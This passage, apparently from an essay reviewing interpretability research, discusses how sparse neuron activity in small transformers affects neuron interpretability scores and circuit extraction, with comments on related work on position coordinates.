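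Sparse neuron activity can make neurons much easier to interpret even when the stream remains dense. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Its stream has 256 coordinates and its weights are dense, but each feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight are active at a time. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe when a neuron is active and then use the description to classify new examples. Accuracy averaged 86.6%, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, 66.7% for a dense model with the same number of neurons, and 50% for guessing.

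Korznikov and colleagues also extracted circuits for 15 prompts. A median of 12 neurons was enough to preserve 95% of the model's probability for its predicted token. They set all the other neurons to zero, so Drori's objection applies to these circuits, but not to the scores for individual neurons. Those scores suggest that at least some of the benefit of sparse training could come from more specialised neurons, without the stream becoming less crowded.

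Most of Gao and colleagues' models have no position vectors, but some early ones came closer to testing separate coordinates by storing each token's position in extra stream coordinates that no layer could write to. Activity in the attention heads became sparser, which Gao and colleagues count as an improvement in interpretability. They don't report a version that added the same position vectors to the shared coordinates, so the benefit may have come from the position information itself.
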